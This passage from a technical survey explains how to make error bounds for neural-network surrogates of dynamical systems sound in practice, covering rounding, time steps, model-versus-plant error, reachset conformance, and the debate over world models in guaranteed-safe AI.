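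Tightening ε region by region avoids part of this tradeoff because it leaves the network unchanged. Edwards and colleagues tested it on the second non-Lipschitz model in ten runs, none of them parallel. For piecewise-linear surrogates, the tightening reduced the average ε from 0.14 to 0.07 and added about two seconds to certification. SpaceEx then finished in six of the ten runs instead of three, and the average time of the successful runs fell from 54 to 40 seconds. For piecewise-constant surrogates, all ten runs succeeded with or without the tightening, but it reduced the average time to compute the reachable sets from 16 to 8 seconds.

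Mathiesen and colleagues' benchmark networks with three layers of 64 units would probably be much harder to turn into automata than the small networks in these studies. The first layer alone can divide the domain into as many as 2,081 regions with two state variables and 43,745 with three. The actual numbers may be far smaller, but they could still exceed the hundred or so modes that automaton tools can usually handle. Mathiesen and colleagues certified error bounds for these networks but did not report reachable sets.

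## Differences between the verified formula and the running program

The proofs so far treat the reference model f and the surrogate N as exact functions of real numbers. The programs that implement them round their results, advance time in steps and sometimes change between versions. Any of these differences can make the actual error larger than ε, even if the proof is correct. The usual fix is to add another term to the inflation.

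### Rounding in the deployed network

Machine-learning libraries usually run networks in single precision, which stores about seven significant digits. Just above 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million), single precision can represent only even numbers, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴. Suppose a programmer changes the x² surrogate so that it adds 2²⁴ to its output and then subtracts 2²⁴. The formula is mathematically unchanged, so its error bound is still 0.0625. But the program now returns zero for every x from 0 to 1, so its error at x = 1 is 1.

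The order of additions can also change the result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use the sum of 512 ones, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴. Adding the ones first gives the correct answer, 512, but starting from 2²⁴ gives 0 because each one is rounded away as it is added. The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. Szász and colleagues built digit-recognition networks whose predictions change with the order. On the same graphics card, one network's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when it processed ten images at a time instead of one.

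Whether such rounding affects inflation depends on how people use the surrogate. If a verifier propagates sets through the exact N and allows for its own rounding, the sets contain every state the reference model can reach, no matter how another copy of the network rounds. But a controller that runs the network to predict the next state uses the rounded output, so its error bound has to include the rounding.

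### False certificates

Most published tests of this problem use image classifiers. A robustness certificate for a classifier is a claim that the network gives the same label to every image within a certain distance of a given image.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested MIPVerify, which encodes a ReLU network as a mixed-integer linear program and solves it with Gurobi. They took 32 certified images from each of two datasets and darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it. Then they searched within the certified distance for an image that the running network labelled differently. They repeated the search for five ways of computing the network's convolutional layers, giving 320 cases. They found an image that disproved the certificate in 82 cases, 32 of which used Winograd convolution, a fast method with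 larger rounding errors.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) notes that these starting images were synthetic, and reports violations for unaltered test images as well.

Gurobi also rounds, so the MIPVerify experiment doesn't separate the verifier's errors from the network's. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) isolated the network's rounding by testing a formally verified certifier that calculates in exact fractions. The certifier still issued false certificates for all three networks, but only at distances of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual distances, Murray found no false certificates for ordinary test images.

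That changed when Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit network and cancelled the effect in the output layer, much like the 2²⁴ in the x² example. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, at least 24 of them falsely.

Szász and colleagues ran ten verifier configurations, including several based on CROWN, on their own networks. All ten missed one change in behaviour that depended on precision and another that depended on a rare order of additions. These were deliberate attacks, and an ordinary surrogate is unlikely to contain anything like them, but the verifiers' guarantees don't rule them out.

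The proven bound for a dynamics model is unsound for the running network if it leaves out rounding error, even when rounding adds only a tiny amount to the prediction error. In a classifier, an equally small rounding error can change the label when two labels are nearly tied.

### Adding a rounding term

If the running network always stays within ρ of the exact N, the triangle inequality limits its distance from f to ε + ρ. Murray derives a limit of this kind layer by layer. If D limits the error entering a layer, the error leaving it is at most

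(s + κa)D + κar + ub,

plus a negligible term for numbers very close to zero. The symbols mean:

- s is the most that the layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector;
- a is the same quantity after every weight has been made positive;
- r limits the length of the layer's exact input, and b is the length of its list of constants;
- u is the largest relative error of one operation, which is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision;
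- κ is (1 + u)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 for a layer with n inputs, or about (n + 1)u when this is small.

The first term is the error carried forward from earlier, and the rest is new error. The formula holds for any order of additions if the program rounds the result of each operation to the nearest number it can represent and no result is too large to store.

For the jet engine, Mathiesen and colleagues certified a network with three hidden layers of 64 units. Suppose a network of this size has s = 2 and a = 4 in each of its four layers, and the constants are all zero. States in the jet engine's domain have length at most √2. With n = 64 for every layer, the formula gives ρ = 0.0007 in single precision, which raises the bound from 0.012 to 0.0127. In double precision, ρ is about 10⁻¹². In half precision, where u is 2⁻¹¹, ρ is more than 6, which is too large to be useful for a domain two units wide.

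In Murray's experiments, allowing for rounding reduced the share of certified digit images from 95.74% to 95.50% and the share of certified colour photographs from 46.12% to 18.90%. Murray attributes the larger loss to the photographs' long input vectors relative to the certified distance. Measuring each certified image's difference from a double-precision run gave a tighter rounding term and raised the share of certified photographs to 30.14%. Also using the sizes of the layers' outputs in that run raised it to 32.95%.

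Another option is to verify the network's source code, including its rounding. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 examples of neural network code. On average, the verifiers gave correct verdicts on 11% of the examples and incorrect ones on 3%, so this approach isn't yet reliable.

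Manino and colleagues also note that ONNX, a common file format for networks, omits details that affect rounding. Mathiesen and colleagues distribute their networks in this format, so anyone calculating ρ for them has to specify how the program will run them.

Rounding can also break a property that a proof relies on. The function x/(1 + |x|) never decreases in exact arithmetic, but Manino and colleagues show that in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. Running a simulator built on this function at the two ends of an interval would therefore not quite bound its outputs in between.

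### Rounding in the verifier

A verifier's own rounding can exclude states that its intervals should contain. In the three-step x² example, the first inflated interval was [0.4875, 0.7625]. Rounding the endpoints to three decimal places, with ties going to the even digit, gives [0.488, 0.762], which cuts off both ends. Outward rounding moves the lower end down and the upper end up, giving [0.487, 0.763]. The same rule applies to every bound the verifier calculates for f − N.

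Outward rounding always encloses the exact result. Szász and colleagues prove that it also encloses the running network's result if the verifier uses the same precision and the same fixed order of operations. Their counterexamples show that it may fail to enclose the network's result if the order is unknown.

Mixed-integer solvers are harder to fix because they usually work in floating point throughout. Jia and Rinard expect solvers that use exact fractions to be too slow for neural networks, and consider directed rounding a more practical way to turn approximate answers into safe bounds. The calculations that produce the constraints, including the big-M constants, also need directed rounding. A third option is to restrict a network's weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough, rounding each result to the nearest permitted value removes all arithmetic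 error.

A proof certificate makes it unnecessary to trust the solver, as with the checkable proofs that Gao and colleagues added to dReal. The semidefinite method's proof for the x² surrogate gives a short example. With y = max(x − 0.5, 0), the proof amounts to the identity

N(x) − x² = x(y − x + 0.5) + y(1 − x).

Every factor on the right is at least zero for x between 0 and 1, so x² never exceeds N(x). A checker only needs to multiply out the right-hand side in exact fractions and confirm the signs, regardless of how the solver found the identity. If the solver's coefficients are slightly wrong, the two sides differ by a small remainder. The checker can bound that remainder and add the bound to ε.

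The checker is a program too, though usually a much simpler one than the solver. Even a machine-checked theory can leave part of the calculation unverified. The proof assistant Rocq checked Murray's theorems, but the Python program that issues the certificates has no machine-checked proof. Murray tested the part of that program that assumes exact arithmetic by comparing its results with those of the verified certifier on three networks.

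### The error of a time step

A simulator usually returns an approximate solution of its differential equation. Euler's method, for example, moves from x(0) to x(0) + h·f(x(0)) in a step of length h. By Taylor's theorem, each component of the exact solution satisfies

xᵢ(h) = xᵢ(0) + h·fᵢ(x(0)) + (h²/2)·xᵢ″(s)

for some time s during the step. If no component of the second derivative exceeds M in absolute value, the Euler step is therefore wrong by at most h²M/2. The second derivative equals the slope of f times f itself, so a verifier can bound it from the formula for f.

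The water tank follows dx/dt = 1.5 − √x, so the second derivative of x is 0.5 − 0.75/√x. Between levels of 0.1 and 10, its absolute value is largest at 0.1, where it is just under 1.88. This bound holds throughout each step because the exact solution can't leave the domain. With h = 0.1, the extra term is 0.005 × 1.88, or 0.0094.

If an Euler program uses a surrogate whose rate is within 0.01 of the true rate, each step needs an inflation of 0.01h for the surrogate's error and 0.94h² for the error from the time step. The last column gives the total over one time unit, ignoring any stretching or shrinking by the model.

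| Step length h | Surrogate term per step | Time-step term per step | Total over one time unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0094 | 0.104 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000094 | 0.0194 |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00000094 | 0.0109 |

Once h is below about 0.01, the surrogate's error is the larger part, so shorter steps gain little.

A surrogate can also imitate the Euler program, with an error bound ε on the next state. Enlarging the surrogate's output sets by ε then ensures that they contain the program's output. To ensure that they also contain the exact solution, the sets are enlarged by ε + h²M/2, where h is the step length and M bounds the solution's second derivative. More advanced simulators have smaller errors, but many choose their step length using an estimate of the error rather than a proven bound. Tools such as Flow* instead compute sets that contain the exact solution.

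### A neural differential equation and its discrete counterpart

*Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) bounds the time-step error between a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) and a residual network (ResNet). A neural ODE has the form dx/dt = f(x), where f is a network. A ResNet with one block takes an input u and returns u + f(u), which is a single Euler step of length 1.

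With h = 1, the difference between their outputs is half the second derivative at an unknown time between 0 and 1. Sayed and colleagues used the reachability tool CORA to enclose every state that the neural ODE passes through over that interval, then bounded half the second derivative over the enclosure. Their derivation uses the same unknown time for every component, although Taylor's theorem can require a different one for each. The final bound is still valid because it is a box, which limits each component separately.

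For a neural ODE with five state variables, a new bound limits each component of the difference to 0.064. An earlier formula gives 0.64 because it multiplies the same number by (eᴸ − 1)/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant, 3.62. *Formal Verification of Neural ODE for Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Vehicles* (Sayed, 2026) describes the new bound as about 16 million times smaller, but this figure compares five-dimensional volumes.

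Sayed and colleagues then verified each network using the reachable set of the other. The ResNet's set had to be inflated because some sampled outputs of the neural ODE fell outside it. The box was small enough to prove both networks safe, while the earlier bound was too loose to prove either one safe.

### Which object the bound refers to

In the trajectory benchmark of Mathiesen and colleagues, a numerical integrator produced the training data, but the verifier compared the network with a closed-form solution. The bound therefore applies to the exact solution of the equations. Errors in the training data could make the network less accurate, but they could not make a proven bound false. To apply the bound to the integrator's output, one would have to add a bound on the integrator's error.

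The closed-form solution must be correct. If someone derives it incorrectly, or enters it incorrectly into the verifier, the verifier can prove a valid bound for the wrong function.

In the Lorenz compression run, the reference model was a large network trained on simulated trajectories. The small network's bound doesn't limit its error relative to the Lorenz equations, because nobody has bounded the large network's error relative to them. If the large network were proven to be within ε₁ of the exact solution after each step, the small network would be within ε₁ + 0.6 of that solution. Testing the large network on more trajectories wouldn't establish ε₁, because tests give only a lower bound on the worst-case error.

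### Lookup tables and switches

Some simulators store a function as a table and join neighbouring entries with straight lines. The reference model is then the interpolated table, not the smooth function behind it. A verifier can encode the straight lines exactly in a MILP, or prove a bound for the smooth function and add the interpolation error. For x² with entries 0.1 apart, the interpolation error is at most 0.1² × 2/8, or 0.0025, so a bound of 0.0625 for the smooth function gives a sound bound of 0.065 for the table.

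A table that returns the nearest entry without interpolating has jumps, and so does a simulator that switches abruptly between formulas. Suppose the thermostat that Henzinger and colleagues analysed turned its heater off at exactly 2 degrees, so that the temperature's rate of change jumped from 3 to −2. A ReLU network is continuous, so it gives almost the same value just below 2 degrees as just above, and its error on one side must be at least 2.5. A sound bound can still exist, but it is too large to be useful.

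Mathiesen and colleagues assume that f is continuous, which excludes such jumps. One repair is to train and certify a separate surrogate for each formula, then have the reachability tool switch between them. Rounding can also make the program switch slightly earlier or later than the exact condition specifies. For states very close to the threshold, the resulting error is the full size of the jump, so a small ρ can't cover it. The tool should allow either formula in a narrow band around the threshold.

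A function with a corner but no jump is easier to handle, because a verifier can split the domain at the corner or use linear bounds, as CROWN does.

### Hidden state and later versions

The original thermostat switches off at 3 and on at 1, so at a temperature of 2 the heater may be on, with a rate of 3, or off, with a rate of −2. A network that receives only the temperature must therefore be wrong by at least 2.5 in one of these cases. The heater's setting is hidden state, which the program stores but the verifier's x doesn't include.

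Simulators can also store earlier inputs, a delayed control signal, or the state of a random-number generator. The verifier has to include in x every such quantity that affects the result, with a range that covers all its possible values. If a quantity's effect is small, the verifier can instead prove a bound on that effect and treat it as a disturbance. Repeated test runs from the same initial settings may never reveal these stored quantities.

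An error bound also applies only to the version of the program that the verifier analysed. Suppose an update changes the reference model from x² to 1.02x². On [0, 1] the two differ by at most 0.02, so adding 0.02 to the surrogate's old bound of 0.0625 gives a sound bound of 0.0825. Without a proven limit on the change, the verifier has to run again. The same applies when the network is retrained. Manino and colleagues note that C libraries can implement the same function differently, so a new mathematics library can also change the results slightly.

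### A checklist for inflation

An inflation is sound for the running program only if it meets every applicable condition in the right-hand column. If it fails one, the sets may still contain every state, but the proof has a gap.

| Item | Sound only on paper | Sound for the running program |
|---|---|---|
| Error bound | The proof assumes that the solver's arithmetic is exact | The solver rounds safely, or a separate program checks its proof |
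| Domain | The bound covers X, but the reference model might leave it | A proof shows that the reference model stays in X |
| Set calculation | The tool rounds to the nearest number | The tool rounds outwards at every step |
| Deployed network | Its precision and order of operations are unknown | The inflation includes ρ wherever a user relies on the network's output |
| Time steps | The user treats simulator output as the exact solution | The inflation includes the time-step error, or the claim covers only the simulator |
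| Reference model | The claim names a different object from the one in the proof | Both name the same object, or a proven bound covers the difference |
| Tables and switches | The verifier uses a smooth formula where the program has corners or jumps | The verifier handles each piece and allows for rounding at thresholds |
| Hidden state | The program remembers something that x leaves out | The domain includes it, or a proven disturbance covers it |
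| Versions | The program or network has changed since the proof | The files match those in the proof, or a proven bound covers the change |

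## Measurements on physical systems and the limit of the guarantee

Most engineers want to know how far a surrogate is from the plant, not just from the reference model. Let p(x) be the plant's actual next state, or its actual rate of change, when its state is x. Then

p(x) − N(x) = [p(x) − f(x)] + [f(x) − N(x)].

The left-hand side is the surrogate's total error. On the right, the difference between the plant and the reference model is the model error, and the difference between the reference model and the surrogate is the surrogate error. The bound ε applies only to the surrogate error. If the model error were at most m, the total error would be at most m + ε by the triangle inequality. But the proofs never use p, so they can't give a value for m.

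### A correct proof and a wrong prediction

A trolley coasts along a level track at 2 m/s and must clear a junction 9 metres ahead within five seconds. The reference model leaves out friction, so it predicts zero acceleration. A surrogate predicts the acceleration from the speed, and a verifier has proved that this prediction is within ε = 0.01 m/s² of the reference model's for every speed from 0 to 3 m/s.

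The surrogate's prediction therefore lies between −0.01 and 0.01. Inflation adds at most 0.01 in either direction, so the calculation allows only accelerations between −0.02 and 0.02. Over five seconds, a constant acceleration a changes the distance travelled by a × 5²/2, or 12.5a. Suppose friction actually slows the trolley by 0.2 m/s².

| | Acceleration (m/s²) | Speed after 5 s (m/s) | Distance after 5 s (m) |
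|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Certified set, at its widest | −0.02 to 0.02 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 9.75 to 10.25 |
| Plant | −0.2 | 1 | 7.5 |

The verifier reports that the trolley clears the junction, but the real trolley is still 1.5 metres short of it. The proof is correct because the set contains the reference model's trajectory. A smaller ε would only narrow the set around 10 metres.

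If the engineers had known that friction never exceeds 0.2, they could have inflated by 0.21. With a surrogate that predicts exactly zero, the set would run from 7.375 to 12.625 metres, which contains the real distance. Friction can only slow a coasting trolley, so they could also have limited the accelerations to between −0.21 and 0.01, which lowers the upper end to 10.125 metres. Either calculation would have shown that the trolley might not clear the junction.

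### Why nobody can prove a bound on the model error

A solver needs a formula or program for every function in its query, and the plant has neither. If an engineer writes a better formula that includes friction, that formula is a new reference model, and the plant can differ from it too.

Measurements can replace a formula, but experimenters can take only finitely many. A different plant could give the same readings and behave differently at an untested state, just as with a simulator that engineers can only run. A plant is also harder to test than a simulator, because experimenters can't set its state exactly or repeat a run under identical conditions.

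The readings are noisy as well. Suppose the trolley's speed sensor can be wrong by up to 0.05 m/s. An acceleration calculated from two readings one second apart can then be wrong by up to 0.1 m/s², so a true deceleration of 0.2 m/s² could appear as anything from 0.1 to 0.3. Taking the readings five seconds apart reduces the maximum error to 0.02 m/s², but gives only an average, which can hide a short stretch of rough track. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) notes that if the data are noisy, its guarantees refer to the measured quantities and not to the true ones.

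The same speed can also lead to a different deceleration next month, because rails get wet and bearings wear. A verifier can find every stored quantity that affects a program's result and include it in x, but nobody can list every quantity that affects a physical system.

Measurements can still refute a claim about the plant. If the sensor shows a deceleration of 0.3, with an error of at most 0.1, then the true deceleration is at least 0.2, so friction is not limited to 0.15.

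### Theorems with an empirical premise

With extra assumptions, measurements do give a bound on the model error. Suppose that the model error has a Lipschitz constant K, that each measured value of it is within ν of the true value, and that every state in the domain is within r of a measured one. The grid argument for sampled errors then gives

largest model error ≤ largest measured model error + ν + K·r.

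For the trolley, measurements at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 m/s cover speeds from 0 to 3 m/s with r = 0.5. If the largest measured model error is 0.21, ν is 0.02 and K is 0.1, the bound is 0.28.

The theorem is still correct, but a verifier can no longer derive K from formulas, as it could for the difference between f and N. For the plant, K = 0.1 is a claim about friction, supported by physical experience and more measurements.

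The claim is false for this trolley. At rest the trolley has no acceleration, but at any nonzero speed it decelerates at about 0.2. The model error therefore jumps at zero speed, and no finite K is large enough. Measurements at 0.5 m/s and above do not reveal the jump. The bound of 0.28 happens to hold here, but the argument for it fails. Friction also caused problems for Lützow and colleagues, who modelled an industrial robot's friction with a smooth curve that is very steep near zero velocity. For some of their models, this steepness made the bounds on the linearisation error grow without limit over several steps.

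An assumed limit on the noise works similarly. Set-membership identification keeps every parameter value consistent with both the data and that limit. Suppose friction is constant and two runs measure it as 0.18 and 0.22.

| Assumed noise limit | Friction values consistent with both runs |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | None |
| 0.03 | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 to 0.23 |

The data rule out the smallest limit, unless friction varied between the runs. They don't show which of the other two is right, so assuming 0.03 gives a more precise answer without any more evidence.

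### Reachset conformance

Another approach is to enlarge a model's uncertainty until it accounts for the data. A model is reachset-conformant to a plant if its reachable set contains every output the plant can produce, at every time step and for every starting state and input sequence. If such a model is verified as safe, the plant is safe too. But as *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) points out, engineers can check this property only for the samples they have, and can't prove it in general.

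In the practical version, engineers add unknown terms to the equations of an ordinary model and give each term its own bound. A linear program then chooses bounds that keep the reachable sets as small as possible while still containing every recorded output.

The trolley model needs only one unknown term, w. It is v(k+1) = v(k) + w with |w| ≤ α, so a trolley that starts at 2 m/s has a speed between 2 − kα and 2 + kα after k seconds. Suppose the readings after one, two and three seconds are 1.80, 1.62 and 1.38 m/s. α must be at least 0.20, 0.19 and 0.207 respectively to contain them, so the program returns 0.207. A later run that loses 0.15 m/s every second stays inside the sets, while a run with a dragging brake that loses 0.3 m/s every second leaves them at the first step.

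Containing each reading separately is a weaker property than inflation provides. Under inflation, every trajectory of the reference model is also a trajectory of the disturbed surrogate. A reachset-conformant model can contain every reading of a run even if none of its trajectories passes through them all. Such a model can support the claim that an angle stays below a limit, but not a claim about the order of events. In tests on a simulated pendulum, the reachset-conformant models of Lützow and colleagues enclosed about 99% of new runs step by step but could reproduce none of them as whole trajectories. Their trace-conformant models, which were required to reproduce whole recorded output trajectories, reproduced about 98% of new runs with sets of nearly the same size.

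The later safety check must also use the same reachability algorithm as the fitting, or a looser one, according to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*. A tighter algorithm could produce sets that no longer contain some of the recorded outputs.

Statistics can extend the result from recorded runs to new ones, under conditions. Suppose the linear program fits d limits to n runs, and the recorded runs and the next one are independent draws from the same distribution. Lützow and colleagues prove, with some technical conditions, that the expected probability of covering the next run is at least

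1 − d/(n + 1).

With five limits and 500 runs, the formula guarantees 99%. Lützow and colleagues also tested the method on measured data from an industrial robot, using seven limits and 200 short recordings. For this test the formula guarantees 96.5%, and the models reproduced about 98% of new recordings. These came from the same 34 robot motions as the recordings used for fitting, so the result doesn't show how the models would do on a different task. Lützow and colleagues say the guarantee does not hold under changed operating conditions.

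### A neural network for a braking system

*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano et al., 2026) applies reachset conformance to a car brake on a test bench. A hydraulic unit receives a commanded pressure and builds up the pressure at the brake after a delay of 0.14 seconds. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues chose conformance over set-membership identification partly because noise limits are rarely easy to justify in advance.

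The data come from eight recorded tests of 1.5 seconds each. In every test, the brake slowed the equivalent of a car travelling at 100 km/h, with a commanded pressure of 54 bar. The tests differed in temperature and in the brake's surface, which was wet in some tests and corroded in one. Fitting an ordinary physics-based model to each test separately gave quite different parameters. For example, one gain ranged from 2.2 to 4.1.

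For part of the study they treated the hydraulic unit as a black box and trained a network with 16 hidden units to predict the next pressure from the last ten measured pressures and the last ten commands. They then added an unknown term to the bias (the constant) of each hidden unit, to the bias of the output, and to the pressure measurement, for a total of 18 terms. The linear program set the limits on 16 of these terms to zero, leaving only the term for one hidden unit, with a limit of 1.74, and the measurement term, with a limit of 0.34.

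An unknown term inside a hidden unit adds uncertainty that varies with the pressures, whereas ordinary inflation widens the output by the same amount everywhere. The hidden units follow an S-shaped curve, so a change in the bias has a large effect where the curve is steep and almost none near its ends, where it is flat.

The resulting sets enclosed all eight measured trajectories. But Lützow and colleagues had used the same eight tests to train the network and set the limits, and the linear program requires the sets to contain those measurements. The enclosure therefore shows that the method works as designed, but doesn't test the model on new data. The sets were also wider than those of the physics-based model, which they attribute to the network's additional approximation error. They show the difference in width in plots but don't give a ratio.

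The check of the physics-based model did use new data. The model's limits came from six of the tests, and its sets also enclosed the data from the other two. Those two were a fairly easy check because they combined temperatures and surface conditions that had each appeared in the first six.

With so few tests, the coverage formula guarantees little. For the physics-based model, with six limits and six tests, it guarantees an expected coverage of 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. For the network, with 18 limits, it gives 1 − 18/9 = −1, which is no guarantee. Guaranteeing 95% expected coverage with that many limits would take 359 tests. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees would need considerably more tests, with varied commands and a wider range of conditions.

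The researchers doubled one of the controller's gains, which took the system outside the recorded conditions. The pressure rose faster, and the physics-based model's old sets missed part of the new trajectory between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. They then recorded one test on the modified system and enlarged the limits to enclose it. For a change that nobody has measured, they suggest adding a margin based on engineering judgement, which they say carries no statistical guarantee.

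The study didn't prove a bound on the error between the network and the physics-based model. A verifier could prove one, since both are defined by formulas, but the bound wouldn't show how far either one is from the behavior of the hydraulic unit.

### Combining a proof with a measurement

When a reference model exists, engineers can add a proven ε to a measured margin m and inflate by the sum. They should report the two numbers separately, because the evidence for them differs. For the trolley, the report might read:

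| Part of the error | Limit (m/s²) | Evidence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate error, ε | 0.01 | Machine-checked proof | Every speed from 0 to 3 m/s |
| Model error, m | 0.23 | 40 runs: largest measured value of 0.21, plus 0.02 for the sensor | Dry track, 5 to 25 °C |

The combined claim is that sets inflated by 0.24 contain the plant's trajectory if the model error stays within 0.23. The sum also includes any allowance for rounding and time steps. Calling 0.24 a "certified bound" would hide the condition, and a reader might rely on the bound on a wet track, where the condition may not hold.

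Separate numbers are also easier to maintain, because the engineers need only a new proof after retraining the network and only new measurements after replacing the wheels.

The measured margin m has to compare the plant with the reference model. A difference measured against the surrogate already includes the surrogate's error at the tested states, so adding all of ε can count part of that error twice. The margin may also be statistical. If m covers the next run with 95% probability, the combined sets contain that run with at least 95% probability, and reducing ε doesn't raise that guarantee.

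Once ε is much smaller than m, reducing it further hardly changes the result:

| Change | ε | m | Inflation | Resulting uncertainty in distance after 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.24 | ±3.0 m |
| Ten times smaller ε | 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.231 | ±2.9 m |
| Friction of 0.2 added to the reference model | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | ±0.5 m |

The last row assumes that the measured deceleration always fell between 0.19 and 0.21. It also requires a new surrogate and a new proof, because the reference model has changed. Changing the model is probably still a better use of effort than tightening ε. A tighter ε can take a lot of computation to certify, and if ε is a tenth of m, removing it would reduce the inflation by only 9%. A very small ε is still worthwhile when the claim concerns the reference model itself, for example when engineers use the surrogate to predict what a simulator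 would return.

### The dispute over world models

AI safety researchers disagree about whether a similar gap undermines proofs about AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI systems provide quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

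Dalrymple and colleagues don't require the world model to be exact. They want it to include every future effect that matters for the specification, to overestimate the range of outcomes where feasible, and to state its own uncertainty. They rank approaches by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded:

- Level 0 has no world model.
- Level 1 uses a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2 uses machine-learned causal models, which developers test against models written by people.
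- Level 3 uses causal models that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4 uses models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws.
- Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification covers every possible world.

A level 4 proof would establish much the same relation as the one between an inflated surrogate and its reference model, except that the laws of physics would be the reference model.

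Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of stated uncertainty in which the world model is wrong with probability at most q at each step. A policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.001, this is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. The proof covers only the model, so the value of q has to come from evidence about the world.

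Critics say this evidence is the hard part. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework has only moved the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, which starts from the specific harms people worry about.

Andrew Dickson makes a related argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which compares the proposal with the models that structural engineers use to estimate tolerances for buildings and bridges. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal, quotes Dickson's main objections. One is that the developers of the Perseverance Mars lander had a guarantee that its onboard software would run correctly, but no proof about the physical landing. Dickson would find the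 claims much more reasonable if they were about rough estimates of failure rates.

The defenders accept that the guarantees are about a model, but their main answer is that a model can be accurate without being exact. The essay's example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Similarly, a trolley model that allows any deceleration up to 0.25 would contain the real trajectory without anyone knowing the exact friction. Finding such a limit is much easier than finding a precise value, but the limit is still a claim about the plant and, like the margin m, is supported by measurement.

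They also propose monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a more cautious controller if the observations depart from the model. This would have worked for the trolley. After one second, the certified speeds run from 1.98 to 2.02 m/s, so with a sensor error of 0.05 m/s, any reading below 1.93 m/s shows that the model is wrong. The real trolley is moving at 1.8 m/s and still has 7.1 metres to go, which leaves time to brake. A monitor is less useful if the accident is the first visible departure from the model. The cautious controller also needs separate evidence that it is safe.

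Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But the existence of such a system would not by itself give a verifier a model that people can inspect, or a proof of how accurate that model is.

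A reply in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that the fundamental laws of everyday matter are already known, and that engineers can design systems that can be verified. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to infer from data.

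The disagreement is therefore largely about which systems conservative models can cover. For a brake or a trolley, engineers can measure a margin that is wide enough to be credible and narrow enough to be useful. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could specify a set of possible behaviours, with safety required under all of them. But a set broad enough to include what people do might also include behaviour that makes every plan unsafe. The essay defending the approach predicts that AI tools will help build better models and argues that the approach deserves serious investment, but doesn't claim that it is certain to succeed.

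*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews research on models that AI systems use for planning and control, and concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish their safety. Errors in observation, memory or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that improve a predictive model as they interact with their environment, while building a simpler symbolic model for a verifier to analyse. The agents would also detect and correct departures from the specification. If they estimate the model's error from their own experience, the estimate is valid only under the conditions that the coverage formula required for the robot and the brake, and a change in the environment can invalidate it.
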